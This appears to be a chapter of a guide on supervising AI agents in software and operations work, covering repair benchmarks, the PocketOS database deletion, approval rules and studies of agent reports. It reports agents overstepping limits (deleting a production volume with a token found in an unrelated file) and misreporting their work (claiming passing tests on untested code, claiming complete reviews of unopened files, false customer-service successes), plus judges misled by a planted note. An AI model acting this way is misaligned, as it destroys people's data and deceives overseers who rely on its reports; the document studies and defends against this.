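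A successful repair was weak evidence that the agent had understood the problem. In the quiet system, Claude Code repaired 54% of the failures it had misdiagnosed, compared with 84% of those it had diagnosed correctly. Restarting a service can clear an alert while leaving the cause in place. Clark and colleagues note that in ITBench, an older benchmark, a loop that only restarted services could pass 8 of 18 repair problems. After any automatic repair, the harness should therefore keep checking whether users' requests succeed, and a person or agent should still look for the cause.

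Letting an agent experiment is much safer when it can undo its actions. Stratus, an agent built to handle system failures, can undo a failed repair before trying another. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it repaired 78.5% of failures when the system was quiet, the highest rate in the study, but only 61.1% when there were disturbances.

*ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026), another live-operations benchmark, only requires agents to diagnose failures. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score in May 2026, at 47% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Newer models have replaced the ones tested on both benchmarks, and current agents probably do better. They would have to do much better before a team could let them make irreversible changes to a live system unsupervised.

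### The PocketOS deletion

An AI agent's deletion of PocketOS's production database on April 24, 2026 shows what can happen when nothing prevents such a change. PocketOS and its cloud provider, Railway, both published accounts. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes that the agent was working in staging and tried to solve a credentials problem by deleting a storage volume, using a token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token only to manage web domains.

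Until Railway recovered the data, PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup. The next morning, customers arrived at car rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but admits that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

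Railway had an earlier warning in a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost* (2026), where a customer asked it to recover a volume deleted on April 13. An employee replied that the 48-hour undo didn't cover deletions requested by programs. Railway could have treated this loss as a failed test and closed the gap before the PocketOS incident, but the gap remained until afterwards.

The cause of a harmful action isn't always this clear. The Decoder summarizes a Financial Times report in which Amazon employees blamed AI agents for outages at the company's cloud service, including one in December 2025. Amazon says a misconfigured role, not AI, caused the December interruption. Under either explanation, a person or an agent had overly broad permissions, so narrower ones would have helped.

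### Which actions need approval

The PocketOS case suggests deciding by what would happen if the agent were wrong. If the system can detect the mistake and undo it quickly, the agent can usually act alone. If the mistake would destroy data, affect people outside the company or weaken a safeguard, a person should approve it first. For the shop, the rules might be:

| Action in production | Rule |
|---|---|
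| Read logs, measurements and table structures | Allowed, with a read-only credential and customers' details removed |
| Release a tested change to a small canary | Allowed if rollback works and the change can't destroy data |
| Return to the previous version | Automatic, if that version still works with the database |
| Restart a failed service | Allowed once, then a person investigates |
| Change the structure of a database | A person approves it after a trial on a copy |
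| Delete data, storage or backups | A person approves the exact item, and deletion takes effect after a delay |
| Change permissions, credentials or backup settings | A person approves it |
| Text or charge many customers | A person approves the message or amount and the list of recipients |

The approval has to come through a channel the agent can't use. If a service asks the caller to type the volume's name before deleting it, an agent can type the name. A separate login or a confirmation on the owner's phone is better.

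The person approving an action also needs enough information to disagree. The request that deleted PocketOS's data identified the volume only by a long code, and the agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. Someone shown the same code might have made the same assumption. The approval screen should show the environment, the amount of data, when the volume was last used, and the date of the newest backup stored elsewhere.

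Even then, people approve things by mistake, as Grigorev did with the Terraform deletion, so the delay before deletion is still necessary. People also review less carefully as the number of approvals grows. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. If the shop's owner has to approve every restart and log query, a request to delete the customer database will be easy to miss among them.

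## Judging an agent's claim that its work is done

Whoever approves a change usually reads the agent's final report first. For the shop, it might be: "Customers can now save a phone number, and all tests pass." There are four possibilities behind the words "all tests pass":

| What happened | In the shop's case | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| The check ran and supports the claim | The upgrade test passed on the submitted code, with a copy of the old table | The output identifies both the code and the database |
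| The check ran but tested something weaker | The test used an empty database | Read what the test sets up and what it compares |
| The check ran on an earlier version | The tests passed, then the agent edited the code again | Compare the tested version with the submitted one |
| The check never ran | The test command crashed at startup, or the agent never ran it | Look for the command and its output |

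A weaker check is the hardest to spot because the agent really does pass it. Most of the early stops on DeployBench were of this kind. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) gives an example from Django. Programs often hold output back and send it in batches, and *flushing* sends it immediately. The task was to make an explicit call to `flush()` on Django's output wrapper pass through to the underlying output. A coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, instead made the wrapper flush after every write and left `flush()` itself ineffective.

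Django's test writes a message, calls `flush()`, writes another message and then checks whether any flush happened. The writes had caused a flush, so the test passed. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the explicit call, the patch failed the test. The patch also crashed on outputs that accept writes but have no `flush()`, although these had worked before the patch.

In another of Gao's cases, the agent's edit used an undefined name in a function that the test runner also calls, so both test commands crashed before any tests started. The agent still claimed a fix. Gao records such runs as "unknown", and counts a repair as supported only if the tests passed on the exact final code. That code is identified by a *digest*, a short string computed from the files that changes when they do. The study covers 118 attempts by two small models at 31 tasks, so it can't show how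 common these problems are.

### What agents get wrong in their reports

To classify false and unsupported claims, Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 cases of misreporting that Tang and colleagues had found. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted or corrected the problem. This left 395 claims, which they compared with the agent's commands, outputs and files. They could classify 339:

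| Problem | Claims | Share of 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | After a 19-millisecond test with a mock client, the agent said a plugin should start normally, but it hung |
| Misreported observation | 45 | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% | The agent said a tool printed no completion message in trial mode, but it did |
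| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent called a new fix "deployed and healthy", but the health result came from an older version |

A few claims fall into more than one category. The 69.3% is a share of claims already known to be faulty, so it doesn't mean that agents overstate their success in 69.3% of reports. Faulty claims that a user noticed and an agent admitted may also differ from those nobody noticed. The separate sample of 435 work reports is a better guide to how often agents make unfaithful claims. In that sample, 162 reports had at least one, and 100 of those had more than one.

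In one of the overstated successes, an agent had to update an existing pull request. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request came from a contributor's *fork*, a separate copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to the main project instead.

The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent looked up which branch the pull request followed and pushed to a branch of that name, but the pull request didn't change. Eventually it realized that it was using the wrong copy of the project, so it connected to the fork and pushed the merge there. This time it checked the pull request itself, which now contained the merge and had no conflicts.

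The tests did pass and the agent did make the first push, but neither showed that the changes had reached the pull request. The agent needed to look at the pull request itself, where the user wanted the changes, because more tests of the code couldn't have shown whether they were there.

Such corrections took a median of three user messages and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. Yang and colleagues compared claims with records and did not judge whether an agent meant to mislead.

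### Reviews that skip files

It is easier to check whether an agent opened a file than whether its code works. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) used this to test agents' reports on five review tasks, such as auditing a billing service with 100 files or checking 240 mathematical proofs. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews.

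The researchers counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file appeared in the agent's tool output. By this generous standard, 67.9% of runs still left a required file unread:

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs | Share of the 774 incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| It missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| It missed files and didn't disclose it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
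| It missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of incomplete runs, or 54.6% of all runs. The misleading share of incomplete runs ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full, but it had opened only one. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service. This was true, but it had never opened 85 of them, and a reader could easily assume it had opened them all. Claude Opus 5 was more helpful in another run, when it described the 113 proofs it hadn't read as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

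Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted gaps missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of those admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. An agent that admits gaps may still have reviewed the files poorly, but the reader knows what still needs checking.

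A second experiment shows that the choice of denominator can reverse a result. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models 600 times with a ban on delegating work to other agents and 600 times with an instruction to delegate. Misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs without delegation to about 31% with it, because the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. As a share of incomplete reviews, however, misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

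These rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary tasks. The researchers made the reviews demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. They suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish, but they didn't test this. They identify overclaiming by comparing the agent's report with its tool calls, which requires no judgment about intent.

### Reports on work that changed after the last test

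Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, had coding agents create new agents, add features to existing ones and improve working ones. For the creation and improvement tasks, they compared each final report with what the coding agent had done, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received:

| | Creation | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 50 | 25 |
| Runs with a final report | 42 | 19 |
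| Reports that asserted completion | 23 | 17 |
| Reports that the records contradicted | 6 | 3 |

The records contradicted nine reports, all of them among the 40 in which the agent claimed to have completed the work. They contradicted none of the 21 in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure.

In four of the six contradicted creation reports, the agent said its code worked but had never run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the file it submitted differed from every version it had run.

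A false report can also come from confusion over versions. In one improvement run, GPT-5.5 described features of its fourth version, but the benchmark had automatically selected the third, which lacked them. The agent may simply have been describing its latest work.

Few reports were contradicted, but the 50 creation runs averaged only 11.2 out of 100 on hidden cases. Wang and colleagues didn't count a report as contradicted just because the delivered agent later failed those cases.

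### False success outside software development

Customer-service agents also report actions that never happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. Advani analyzed 9,876 simulated conversations, of which 1,730 failed, and looked for failures in which the agent's last message claimed success:

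| Service | Conversations | Failures | False successes, as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

Overall, 616 conversations ended in false success, which is 36% of failures but only about 6% of all conversations. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the result, which may have discouraged false claims. But telecom was the only service where the customer could do this, and it may differ from the rest in other ways.

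Advani also examined AppWorld, where agents write code to handle personal tasks such as payments and shopping. Of 1,879 failures, agents had recorded 75.8% as successes. The count excludes failures with no recorded status and those from two agent designs that always record success when they finish. The models, such as GPT-4o, are old, so the figure isn't a current rate for personal assistants.

### How well software detects false reports

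Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to break a report into separate claims and compare each with the agent's earlier commands and outputs. Its instructions draw on the categories of error from their study. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, alongside the same model with a simple request to find unfaithful claims:

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
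| Unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.9% | 78.8% |

FaithDetector found 421 unfaithful claims, missed 63 and raised 42 false alarms. In one report, it detected that a list described as having "infinite scroll" had a "Load more" button instead. In one false alarm, it flagged a claim about a file because the agent hadn't separately confirmed that the file existed, even though a successful installation normally creates it.

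This is far better than the 53% accuracy of the model reviewers in BOBA-Bench, but those reviewers had the harder job of deciding whether code was correct. FaithDetector only checks whether the agent's records support its claims. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors.

Advani had model judges read the customer-service conversations, and they did little better than chance at separating false from real successes. The best scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A much simpler program that learned from word patterns scored about 0.83 on new tasks. When the program flagged 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, but half of its flags were false alarms.

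The best judge caught only 13% of false successes at the same flag rate, but the comparison is unfair because nearly half of the conversations in the judges' test were false successes. Flagging 10% of those conversations could catch at most about a fifth of the false successes. The simple program also needs examples from each new setting, because it did much worse when it was moved between airline and retail conversations. Both kinds of detector can help a team choose which reports to examine first, but neither is accurate enough to decide on its own which work to accept.

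### What to ask the agent

A detector that checks claims won't find a problem the agent never mentioned. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents' reports leave out. For 37 coding tasks, the researchers wrote 4,799 questions about facts in the agents' full records, such as failed attempts and remaining risks. A model that read only the reports answered 52.0% correctly, compared with 92.7% for one that read the full record. The agents themselves answered 93.6% correctly when asked.

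In one Django task, an agent found that a password change could cause a server error on some sites when the user returned on another device. Its reports didn't include what triggered the error. The agent had that information, so it might have given it if asked directly.

However, Xu and colleagues wrote their questions from the full record, which a user normally hasn't read. A fixed list of questions is a practical substitute. "Which columns does this code expect in the live table, and how do you know they exist?" is more useful than "Are you sure it works?"

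### An acceptance procedure

In Jarmak's design for agent systems, an agent's report can only mark work as ready for verification, and independent evidence has to complete it. The person accepting the work can ask for seven things:

1. **The exact version** that the agent tested and the one it submitted, identified by a commit or digest.
2. **An environment identifier**, such as the container image, and the data that the tests used.
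3. **The commands** that the agent ran, in full.
4. **The raw output**, including errors and the number of tests.
5. **The tests skipped**, with reasons.
6. **The assumptions left unchecked**, especially about the target system.
7. **One independent rerun** of the most important check, on the submitted version in a clean environment.

The harness should collect the first five from its own logs so that they don't depend on the agent's memory, but the agent has to supply the assumptions.

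Suppose the shop's agent reports: "Customers can now save a phone number. All 42 tests pass, and existing customers are unaffected." In this invented case, the owner receives the following:

| Evidence | What the owner receives | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | The agent tested commit `a41c` and submitted `b07e` | The agent changed the code after testing it |
| Environment | Image `shop-test-12`, with an empty database | The tests didn't use the old table |
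| Commands | `pytest tests/` | The agent asked for the whole suite |
| Raw output | `41 passed, 1 skipped` | "All 42 tests pass" is false |
| Skipped tests | The upgrade test, because its copy of the old database was missing | Nothing supports the claim about existing customers |
| Unchecked assumptions | The live `customers` table has a `phone` column | The feature depends on something nobody has confirmed |
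| Independent rerun | The upgrade test on `b07e` fails with `no such column: phone` | The change doesn't work with the shop's database |

The owner could reject the report before the rerun, because the most important test was skipped. The rerun gives the agent an exact error to work on. The agent's work still has some value, because the feature worked on an empty database, at least before the last edit.

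If a model carries out the rerun, it shouldn't read someone else's verdict first. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four model judges tools to inspect finished work, then added a false note saying an expert had already reviewed it. The note caused judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had migrated, then failed the work because the note called it incomplete.

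For the two Claude judges, 67% to 75% of these reversals happened after the judge had reached the right conclusion. Asking a judge to look for a particular fault influenced it much less than stating that the fault was there. Brown and colleagues didn't test the effect of an agent's own report, but the report is easy to withhold. The checker needs the request, the submitted version and the test instructions. It can compare its result with the report afterwards.

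After the repair, a good report would be: "Commit `c93d` passed all 42 tests, including the upgrade test, in image `shop-test-13` with a copy of the shop's table structure. I have not tested it with the live account's permissions." The owner should repeat the upgrade test on `c93d`, because the earlier rerun tested only `b07e`, and then test `c93d` with the live account's permissions before release.

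No study has tested this procedure as a whole. It would be excessive for a corrected spelling mistake, and Yang and colleagues suggest concentrating on claims that determine what people accept, merge, deploy or build on. For a small change, the version, the raw output and a quick look at the result may be enough. A change to the shop's customer database warrants all seven items.
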